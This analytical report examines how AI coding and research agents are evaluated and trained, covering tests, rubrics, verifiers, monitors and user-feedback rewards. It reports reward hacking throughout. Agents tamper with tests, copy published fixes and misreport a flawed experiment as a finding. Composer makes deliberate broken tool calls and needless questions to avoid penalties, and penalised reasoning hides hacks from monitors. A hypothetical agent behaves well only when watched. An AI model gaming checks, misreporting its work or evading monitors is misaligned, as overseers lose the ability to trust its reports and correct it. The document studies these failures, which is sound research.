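The longer changes did worse, as expected if larger tasks have more qualities that the tests don't check. But the 2025 study also used an older model and different reviewers. The maintainers in 2026 had instructions to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study. That difference alone can't explain the results, since each of the 15 earlier changes had at least three of the five kinds of fault. Measuring the effect of size would require a study that varied only the length of the task.

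Neither study shows that agents are unable to do better. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR's staff estimated that the four changes that passed the tests in 2025 needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the average task. Better instructions might remove many of the faults, and the 2026 study tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

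Tests can also reject good work. Developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. METR did not choose these changes at random, so this is only a rough estimate.

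### Disagreement among experts

To find out how consistent maintainers are, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore treats 68 percent as the human standard, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scores 50 percent on the adjusted scale. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

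This disagreement limits how accurate any measure can be. An automatic judge that perfectly reproduced the projects' original decisions would still disagree with the new reviewers on 32 percent of these changes. An agent trained on one reviewer's decisions will partly learn that reviewer's taste. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, however, because the maintainers reviewed old versions of their projects without the usual automatic checks.

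The maintainers agreed much more about how close the work was to completion. On average, they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being ready. METR repeated its analysis more leniently, counting a change as successful if it was more than 80 percent of the way there. The models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

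### High scores on unacceptable work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, one attempt per task and about the same background information as a new employee.

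The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers. As a result, 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and the agent reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. Under a rubric, such a report might earn credit for its code, chart and clear writing even though its main conclusion is wrong.

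In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a leading benchmark score did not guarantee work that this employer would accept.

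The finding that no model succeeded depends partly on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If it continues to remove tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. The results also reflect one employer's standards.

As a rubric gains criteria, an agent's average score can stay high while its chance of meeting all of them falls. If an agent meets each criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. With $p=0.95$, the average score is 95 percent however long the rubric is, but the chance of meeting every criterion is 60 percent for ten criteria and 0.6 percent for a hundred. The actual chance is higher because real failures tend to occur together. Even so, an agent could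 score well on long rubrics while almost never delivering finished work, even if the rubrics omit nothing.

An average score over many tasks can also hide failures on some of them. Leading models doubled their average scores on HealthBench within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that performance was a third lower in the worst case and that the models still handled emergencies unreliably.

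### How companies check agents in use

Most organisations don't have the resources to write a rubric with hundreds of criteria for each task. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about agents in real or trial use. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74 percent used human review, 52 percent a language model as judge, and 42 percent fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39 percent combined human review with a model judge.

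The interviews help explain why people remain involved. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with expected results) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Regulated fields had little public data to build a benchmark from, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One supplier adapted its agent so much for each client that a common benchmark was impractical. Seven teams needed expert review because their tests covered too little of the task.

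Late results were another problem. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes show up only as financial losses or delays for patients. Coding teams were an exception because they could compile a program and run its tests immediately.

Some teams have a model judge rate its confidence in each answer. Experts then review the answers with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would discover wrong answers that received high ratings. Teams also limit how much can go wrong before a person checks the work. In 68 percent of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

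These percentages describe a small group in 2025, mostly reached through the researchers' professional networks and events. Even with a random sample of 31, the 74 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The interviews are better evidence of why teams rely on people than the survey is of how many teams do so.

Expert reviewers also need evidence they can inspect. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83 percent had published their code. Only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 percent described any method of checking that a result was new. An expert who receives a finished paper from such a system may be unable to tell whether its main result is typical or the best of many attempts.

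### Incidents reported by users

Users of a deployed agent sometimes notice faults that reviewers missed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, drawn from posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model assigned each report to one or more categories. It labelled 217 reports (6.0 percent) as reward hacking and 87 (2.4 percent) as metric spoofing. Because a report can have both labels, the two categories together cover between 6.0 and 8.4 percent of reports. The most common label was overeagerness, at 43.4 percent.

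The share of reports that count as reward hacking depends heavily on the definition. An accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes every one of the more than three thousand reports as reward hacking, because it attributes overeager and careless behaviour to imperfect rewards in training. That explanation may be right in many cases, but a user's post rarely gives enough information to rule out a simple misunderstanding.

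Neither figure measures how often reward hacking occurs in use. The collection doesn't record how many sessions went well, so 217 reports could come from a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than a slightly misleading summary. The published set also excludes posts from X and any report that the classifier labelled with less than 90 percent confidence, which may remove some kinds of incident more often than others. Reports could increase from one month to the next just because more people were using agents or writing about them.

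The reports are still useful as examples of what can go wrong, and developers can turn them into new tests. But the reports will tend to omit successful reward hacking, because a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to report a problem.

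## Training experiments with richer measures of success

If tests and rubrics miss much of what experts want, a developer can write a more complete measure and train the agent on it. In recent experiments, better measures have usually improved the agent. The clearest gains came from giving the verifier a fuller record of what the agent did, but some attempts to add detail made the measure worse.

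### Experts who tune a reward by hand

A reward given only for completing the task is often too rare to learn from, as winning is in NetHack. Developers therefore practice reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for progress, and adjust the numbers until training works. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design rewards the same way. Each person had an hour to train the best agent they could, with a bonus for the ten best results.

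The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent was not hungry. Participants wrote a proxy reward by assigning a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

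Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some placements of the food and water. One participant chose −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1 for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. An agent with this reward can stay at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and collect up to 0.3 points a step indefinitely, although the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of the states. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching it before getting thirsty, and it loses a point for each step back that it takes hungry and thirsty. The best policy is then to keep drinking and never eat. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants judged how good each state was in itself, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

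The shaping was also unnecessary. All the available algorithms could learn directly from the true objective, yet 97 percent of participants shaped the reward. In many cases, shaping introduced a misspecification that a count of well-fed steps would have avoided.

A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Using three standard algorithms, the researchers retrained agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68 percent) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one algorithm. One participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward.

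Participants tried about four rewards each, so someone choosing among them at random would usually miss the best one for at least one of the three algorithms. The 68 percent figure is therefore evidence that rewards tuned in one set-up often did poorly in another, but not that tuning was worse than guessing.

A larger computer experiment by the same team gives stronger evidence. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the resulting agents did the real task, then changed how heavily the agents discounted later rewards and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Both results come from one toy world in which four numbers define the reward, while a reward for a large task has many more numbers that could be wrong.

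### Three demands on a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen language models, sets out three requirements for a verifier. Scalability means the verifier is practical to run on the very large number of attempts that training produces. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the score reflects. Robustness means the judgements stay correct for varied and adversarial attempts, including those of an agent that keeps improving. The team argues that common verifiers each meet only two of these requirements.

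| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes | No, it checks only a thin layer of intent | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Faithfulness is close to evaluation coverage, but it also requires sensible weights. Robustness is separate, because an agent can earn reward by faking the qualities on a checklist even when the checklist includes every quality that matters. The table rates experts somewhat too highly, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

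The Qwen Team tested four kinds of reward. One is based on users' replies, and the other three concern code repair, web pages and whole software projects.

### A monitor for code repair

The code-repair agent trained on real bug fixes and new features from GitHub, and its reward was whether its code passed the tests. Some of the tasks were unusable. The instructions for one were only the words "do-while loop", but its tests also checked unrelated operators. The tests for another required a misspelled output message. The team had an agent inspect the tasks and filter out those with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the rest gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

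Good tests can still reward a bad method. The team had removed later versions of the code from each project's history and blocked network access where the task didn't need it. It then searched the agent's records for seven kinds of shortcut. Attempts with five of these, including tampering with tests and writing code around the visible ones, passed less often than the average of 60 percent. Copying an existing solution occurred in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72 percent of those passed. More tests of the finished code would not catch this, because the copied code may be entirely correct.

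The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including the commands, network requests and files opened. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original fix, and attempts that match one receive a lower reward. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds any it finds to the list of patterns.

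| Average over three benchmarks | Trained on tests alone | Trained on tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| All flagged attempts, passed or failed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The third row is the sum of the first two. The monitored agent passed the tests less often overall, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the agent that hacked.

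A pass counts as clean if the monitor found nothing, and the same monitor supplied the penalty during training. The clean rate is therefore also a proxy that training optimised. An agent that discovered a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. Undetected shortcuts could explain the whole 20-point gain only if they accounted for a third of the monitored agent's clean passes, or more if the other agent also used some. That seems unlikely given the regular reviews, but the figures don't rule it out.

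The monitor may also flag honest work, which would make the unmonitored agent look worse than it was. The team's catalogue of shortcuts includes an agent that was told to leave the tests alone and wrote a separate new test file, possibly just to reproduce the bug. A flagged attempt might also have passed without the shortcut. Among unflagged attempts, about 65 percent passed when the agent was trained without the monitor and 61 percent when it was trained with it. The monitor seems to have changed how the agent worked more than how many problems it could solve.

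This is still useful to anyone with a new bug, which has no published fix to copy. A test on such bugs, or a review by people who don't know which agent did the work, would give better evidence than the clean rate.

### Judges that operate a web page

Judging a web page involves more criteria than judging a bug fix, so the Qwen Team wrote longer measures for web tasks. Its checklists for 671 of these tasks averaged 25.9 items. Just over a third of the items checked whether features worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A language model scored each item using the code and screenshots.

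This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but in head-to-head comparisons it agreed with the human verdict only 34 to 41 percent of the time. Errors on single pages can cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so a judge may rank models well even if it is unreliable on any one page. Those errors matter much more in training, because training rewards individual pages.

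When the team trained agents against judges given only code and screenshots, the agents wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. Another checklist item might not have prevented this, because the checklist already covered whether features worked. The judge had to infer that from the code, and it apparently treated more code as a sign of more functionality.

The team's solution was to test each page by using it. A model first lists actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program performs them in a real browser and records what happens, and the judge scores the recording together with the code. A button that does nothing now fails, however much code is behind it. Agents trained this way reached higher test scores, and the length of their output stayed stable.

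In a separate experiment, the team used this judge to select from four attempts at each task, then trained a partly finished model on the selected attempts. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human score is the better evidence, because the automated benchmark relies on the same kind of judge. Both comparisons are with the model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the judge's choices.

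The judge plans every action in advance, so it can't follow up on anything unexpected. The Qwen Team also has no good automatic measure of qualities that people notice at once, such as smooth animation or a comfortable layout.

### Longer instructions for an evaluating agent

For whole projects built from a written description, the team used an agent as the verifier. The agent turns the description into a checklist, examines the finished code and gives it an overall score. To test this verifier, the team took 104 tasks that already had test suites and treated the test results as approximate ground truth. The team collected up to four attempts at each task by different models, then checked how often the verifier gave its highest score to the attempt with the best test result.

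The team studied the evaluator's mistakes and extended its instructions to prevent them. In the table, the shortfall is how far the chosen attempt's test score fell below the best attempt's, averaged over all tasks.

| Version | What the added instructions addressed | Best attempt chosen | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judging code by reading it, without running it | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
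| 2 | Testing parts but never the whole program | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Repairing the code before judging it, or excusing its failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
| 5 | Further procedures and long lists of forbidden commands | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The Qwen Team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help, while very detailed ones overwhelm the model. This is plausible, but the evidence that performance declines is weak. With about a hundred tasks, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. In another of the team's comparisons, apparently the same model with the version 4 instructions chose the best attempt only 62.6 percent of the time. The evaluator also ranked attempts overall about as well with version 5 as with version 4.

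From version 1 to version 4, the evaluator chose the best attempt more often, but its average shortfall did not fall because the average loss from a wrong choice rose from about 20 points to about 27. Using a better model helped more clearly. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best attempt 70.4 percent of the time and had an average shortfall of only 5.2 points.

The team then used an evaluator to select training examples for a smaller model that scored 11.41 on a project-building benchmark. Training on 9,139 selected examples raised the score to 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 available examples gave 24.75. Most of the improvement came from training on examples, even randomly chosen ones. Selecting them with the evaluator added about two points, a gain that matters most when examples are scarce or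 training time is limited.

### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen Team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent becomes more capable, so verifiers must improve along with agents. In the code-repair experiment, the unmonitored agent's pass rate could stay high late in training while its clean rate fell sharply. Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment with a reward model refitted on real results also supports this conclusion.

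However, the code-repair experiment compares an agent with no monitor to one whose monitor the team kept revising, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions. A third agent, trained with the original list of patterns throughout, would have shown how much they contributed.

The conclusion is too strong as a universal rule. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. A verifier has an easier job, because it only has to judge the attempts it receives and can reject any that are unclear. A proof checker can stay the same while the systems that search for proofs improve. The conclusion is more convincing for web pages and other open-ended work, where an agent can often make its work look good with less effort than it would take to make it good. A more capable agent is better placed to find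 out how.

A verifier improved alongside one agent may be less effective for training another, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model on comparisons of an agent's behaviour while the agent was learning from that same reward model. Then they froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice between comparisons improved its performance but worsened the new agent's.

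McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons eventually showed almost only good running, so the reward model never learned to guide an untrained agent. In a simpler environment, averaging five reward models prevented the failures. These simulations are small, but they show that a reward can produce a good agent without describing the task well. A developer who switches to a new model may have to rebuild the verifier. Frequently revising the verifier also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may reflect a change in the verifier rather than in the agent.

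### Verifiers written by agents

If verifiers need constant revision, experts can't write them all by hand. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a coding agent writes the verifier from the task description and the starting state of the environment. The agent sees no reference solution and, on most of the benchmarks, no attempts, since none exist yet. Veritas gives the agent a list of the evidence the verifier will have, nine principles for writing checks, and a library of 19,603 rules from law, finance, banking and airlines.

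In a banking example, a service agent had to verify a customer's identity before handling a request. The researchers removed the step that recorded the check but left the conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth. A verifier written without the three aids accepted the conversation as proof. The verifier written with Veritas rejected the attempt because its list of evidence called for a record in the database.

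The researchers measured how well such verifiers agreed with the official ones on four benchmarks, after removing tasks and attempts whose official verdicts they had found unreliable. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Veritas scored between 0.47 and 0.79 and beat the best of seven ordinary coding agents on every benchmark, by 0.03 to 0.08. Those leads are small, since two runs of the same set-up differed by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, OpenAI's own coding agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks with usable results.

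Agent-written verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. They rejected 97 percent of empty attempts and 89 percent of incomplete or damaged ones. Some verifiers written by other agents failed because those agents guessed an exact answer that the task data did not determine.

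Giving an agent extra information can make its checks less accurate. On customer-service tasks, an agent given the evidence list and the rules but not the writing principles wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Its agreement with the official verdicts was 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the same agent with none of the three aids and 0.79 for the full system.

Official verifiers more often make the opposite mistake and accept faulty work. Zhang and colleagues considered the hand-written verifiers of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the strongest they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, these verifiers still gave full marks after the researchers removed a piece of a correct solution. In another benchmark, a data-processing check gave full marks to output that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".

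In training, a lenient verifier rewards incomplete work, while a strict one discards good attempts and favours solutions in the form its author expected. Even a strict verifier can accept mostly faulty work if correct attempts are rare. At roughly the Terminal-Bench rates, a verifier accepts 45 percent of correct attempts and 11 percent of faulty ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 80 percent of the accepted ones are correct, but if one in ten is correct, that share falls to 31 percent. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained agents against these verifiers, so nobody knows how the error rates would change under optimisation.

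### Effects on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use a second model to check it for signs of reward hacking. A misspecified reward can weaken this safeguard even if it scores only the final answer. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards designed to favour the wrong behaviour. The models learned that behaviour, but their reasoning often continued to discuss the task as stated, and a monitoring model flagged only 18 percent of the hacking attempts on average. Teaching the models to state what the reward favoured made hacking much easier to detect but also produced more false alarms. The rewards contradicted the stated task far more directly than most real ones do, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of how often a monitor would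 catch hacking after ordinary training.

Penalising a model's reasoning can hide reward hacking further. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

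## Rewards taken from users and real outcomes

Constantly revising a verifier is expensive, so a developer might prefer a reward that comes directly from use. For example, a billing service could base the reward on whether customers pay or dispute their invoices, without anyone having to write a criterion. Some companies already train their products on how users respond. This has improved the products in ways that tests would miss, but it has also rewarded them for avoiding difficult tasks and telling people what they want to hear.

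### The proposal to reward measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn from grounded rewards, which are signals that arise in the environment as a result of the agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials science agent from the measured strength of a material. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent that depends on such scores can't discover a strategy whose merits the expert doesn't recognise. Human feedback can still be grounded if it reports a consequence, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it.

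A single signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users steer the choice. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and produce the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and that feedback would adjust the network. In a simplified form, with measured signals $g_i$ and weights $w_i$, the two levels are

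$$\pi_w=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_i w_i g_i\Big],\qquad w^*=\arg\max_w\,\mathbb E\big[u(\pi_w)\big],$$

where $u$ is the user's satisfaction. The agent does most of its learning at the first level, from plentiful measurements. The second level needs only occasional feedback, which Silver and Sutton expect to identify and correct misalignment over time.

Suppose the billing agent's reward is the money it collects minus $w$ times the number of complaints on record, and it can work in three ways.

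| Way of working | Money collected | Complaints on record |
|---|---|---|
| Careful invoicing | 8 | 2 |
| Aggressive chasing | 10 | 6 |
| Overcharging, with the complaint form hidden | 11 | 0 |

If the agent has discovered only the first two, the proposal works well. When $w$ is below 0.5, the agent chases customers aggressively. The owner complains, $w$ rises above 0.5, and careful invoicing becomes the best policy.

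### Where steering by users could fail

The third row leads to a serious objection, because an agent that overcharges and hides the complaint form scores 11 whatever the weight, so no value of $w$ makes careful invoicing best. Feedback only selects among the rewards that the network can express, so it can't help if the same harmful behaviour scores highest under all of them. The owner, who sees record income and no complaints, might not ask for a change.

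The owner could then phone a random sample of customers. If the calls reveal nine complaints in the third case and the same numbers as before in the other two, careful invoicing again scores highest for any $w$ above 0.5. The objection therefore holds only if every reward has a harmful loophole, including rewards with signals that developers add later. Proponents argue that after each repair the agent can find the next easiest loophole, such as influencing which customers get a call. Nobody has proved this for all rewards, but Silver and Sutton don't explain how to find a reward without such a loophole.

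Loopholes are more dangerous if nothing except the reward restrains the agent. Language models learn much of their behavior by imitating human text, which includes a good deal of ordinary decency. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience would find out how people treat each other, but knowing this would give it no reason to do the same. People's concern for others probably depends on innate drives, which nobody knows how to write into a reward function. Today's products don't learn almost entirely from their own experience, because their developers start with a language model and then add reinforcement learning. The description better fits the agents Silver and Sutton predict, whose own experience would eventually dwarf the human data.

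The objection also depends on timing. Developers usually correct an agent by watching for bad behaviour and then changing the reward or the training environment. An agent that plans months ahead could treat this correction as an obstacle to a high reward, and behave well only while people are watching. It would also judge its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, which may be badly wrong for an action it has never tried. Feedback corrects the estimate only after the agent acts, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another company's computers. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger, but would also give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want.

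Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that an agent that keeps learning gets feedback on each new thing it tries, so unfamiliar situations soon become familiar, at least when its mistakes are reversible. They can also point out that companies have a commercial reason to remove cheating, and that an agent that can learn to value a correct answer can presumably learn to value an honest report. However, commercial pressure discourages only cheating that customers or developers detect, so it could produce an agent that behaves well in every case anyone has checked but badly in a rare one.

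The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can notice and reverse harm before it becomes serious. Armstrong and colleagues' proofs add a difficulty, because an agent may influence the feedback meant to correct it. No current product tests what happens when an agent hides its plans from its developers, but product records do show how well user feedback exposes simpler exploits.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

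The simplest well-documented example is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor. It predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

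$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

on average, so the model should make one only when $p$ is above 25 percent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, and of whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code. Without a term for size, the model could score well by offering only trivial completions.

The training method assumes that users judged suggestions made by the same version that is being updated. Cursor therefore has to release each version before it can collect data for the next, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues cite Tab in arguing that deployed agents with a usable reward should never stop learning.

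The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain came almost entirely from fewer interruptions. If the old model had an acceptance rate of 30 percent, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. This benefits programmers, and an ordinary test suite wouldn't measure it. But acceptance reflects only a programmer's first impression, because they can accept a line and delete it a minute later.

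### Two exploits in a coding agent

Composer, Cursor's agent for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they train Composer on live use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people's work with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version for regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

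In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are small. For example, if 20 of every 100 replies were dissatisfied, a 3.13 percent fall would leave 19.4. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, although this much traffic makes it possible to measure small differences accurately. The comparison also relies on the same kinds of user response as the reward, so it could miss the same faults that the reward misses.

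Composer found two ways to avoid being penalised for failure, and the same calculation explains both. Suppose an edit that the user accepts earns 1, a rejected edit costs $c$, and avoiding the edit earns 0. An edit with a chance $p$ of success is worth $p-c(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

| Cost of a rejected edit | The agent edits if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
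| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

The first row matches the Tab example, where the penalty for a rejection is a third of the reward for an acceptance. Withholding suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted is the right policy for a feature that interrupts people with unrequested suggestions, but an agent that applies the same policy to its assigned work may abandon every hard task.

Composer's first exploit used broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward. If $c=1$, a task with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4 if the agent tries it and 0 if a broken call removes the example. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call carries the same penalty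 as a rejected edit, trying is always at least as good, because it has some chance of success.

The second exploit was subtler because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too much. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

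Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but an example penalty shows the difficulty. If the reward subtracts $q$ for an unnecessary question, the agent edits when $p$ exceeds $(c-q)/(1+c)$. With $c=1$ and $q=0.4$, this lowers the threshold from 50 to 30 percent. Applying the same penalty to every question would also discourage the useful ones, so the reward has to distinguish an ambiguous request from a merely difficult one.

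The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar additions to Composer's reward outside live training. The developers added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. They also watched for new habits during training and added more rewards when needed. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it started using the command line for everything.

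Even the penalty for taking too long needed some design. It depends on a weighted total $x$ of six quantities, including tokens of reasoning, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}.$$

$k$ and $q$ set how sharply the curve bends. With $k=1$ and $q=\tfrac12$, a little extra effort at the start adds ten times as much penalty as the same effort after 99 units. The agent therefore has a strong reason to finish easy requests quickly but can still work at length on hard ones.

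### Whether users are harder to fool than benchmarks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but the reward may not capture what users want.

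Composer's two exploits give the claim little support, because neither depended on fooling a user. Anyone who received a broken tool call or a pointless question could see that the work wasn't done. Cursor made the mistake when it turned these failures into rewards. It discarded the broken tool calls, and it treated a question with no edit as neutral. Engineers could correct the second error only after they noticed that the rate of edits was falling.

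Developers can also monitor simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent first deleted a feature from a program and the model then had to rebuild it. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find both workarounds. Live use therefore has the advantage of supplying extra evidence, which is most useful for faults that get in the user's way.

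### What programmers' replies contain

A written reply can contain more of this evidence than a click. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior software engineers at its company used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply from the engineers as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. The model had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt.

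Excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of user replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive, so about 85 percent of the replies that expressed a view were negative. Satisfied users rarely said so and usually moved on to the next request. More than half of the negative replies concerned errors in carrying out the work, and another fifth concerned misunderstandings. Only 6.3 percent objected to the assistant doing more than the user had asked.

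The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. The simplest trained the model to imitate everything the assistant had done. The second did the same but gave more weight to work that users liked and less to work they disliked. The third, Span-KTO, made the model more likely to produce work that drew a positive reply and less likely to produce work that drew a negative one, while still training it to imitate the neutral parts.

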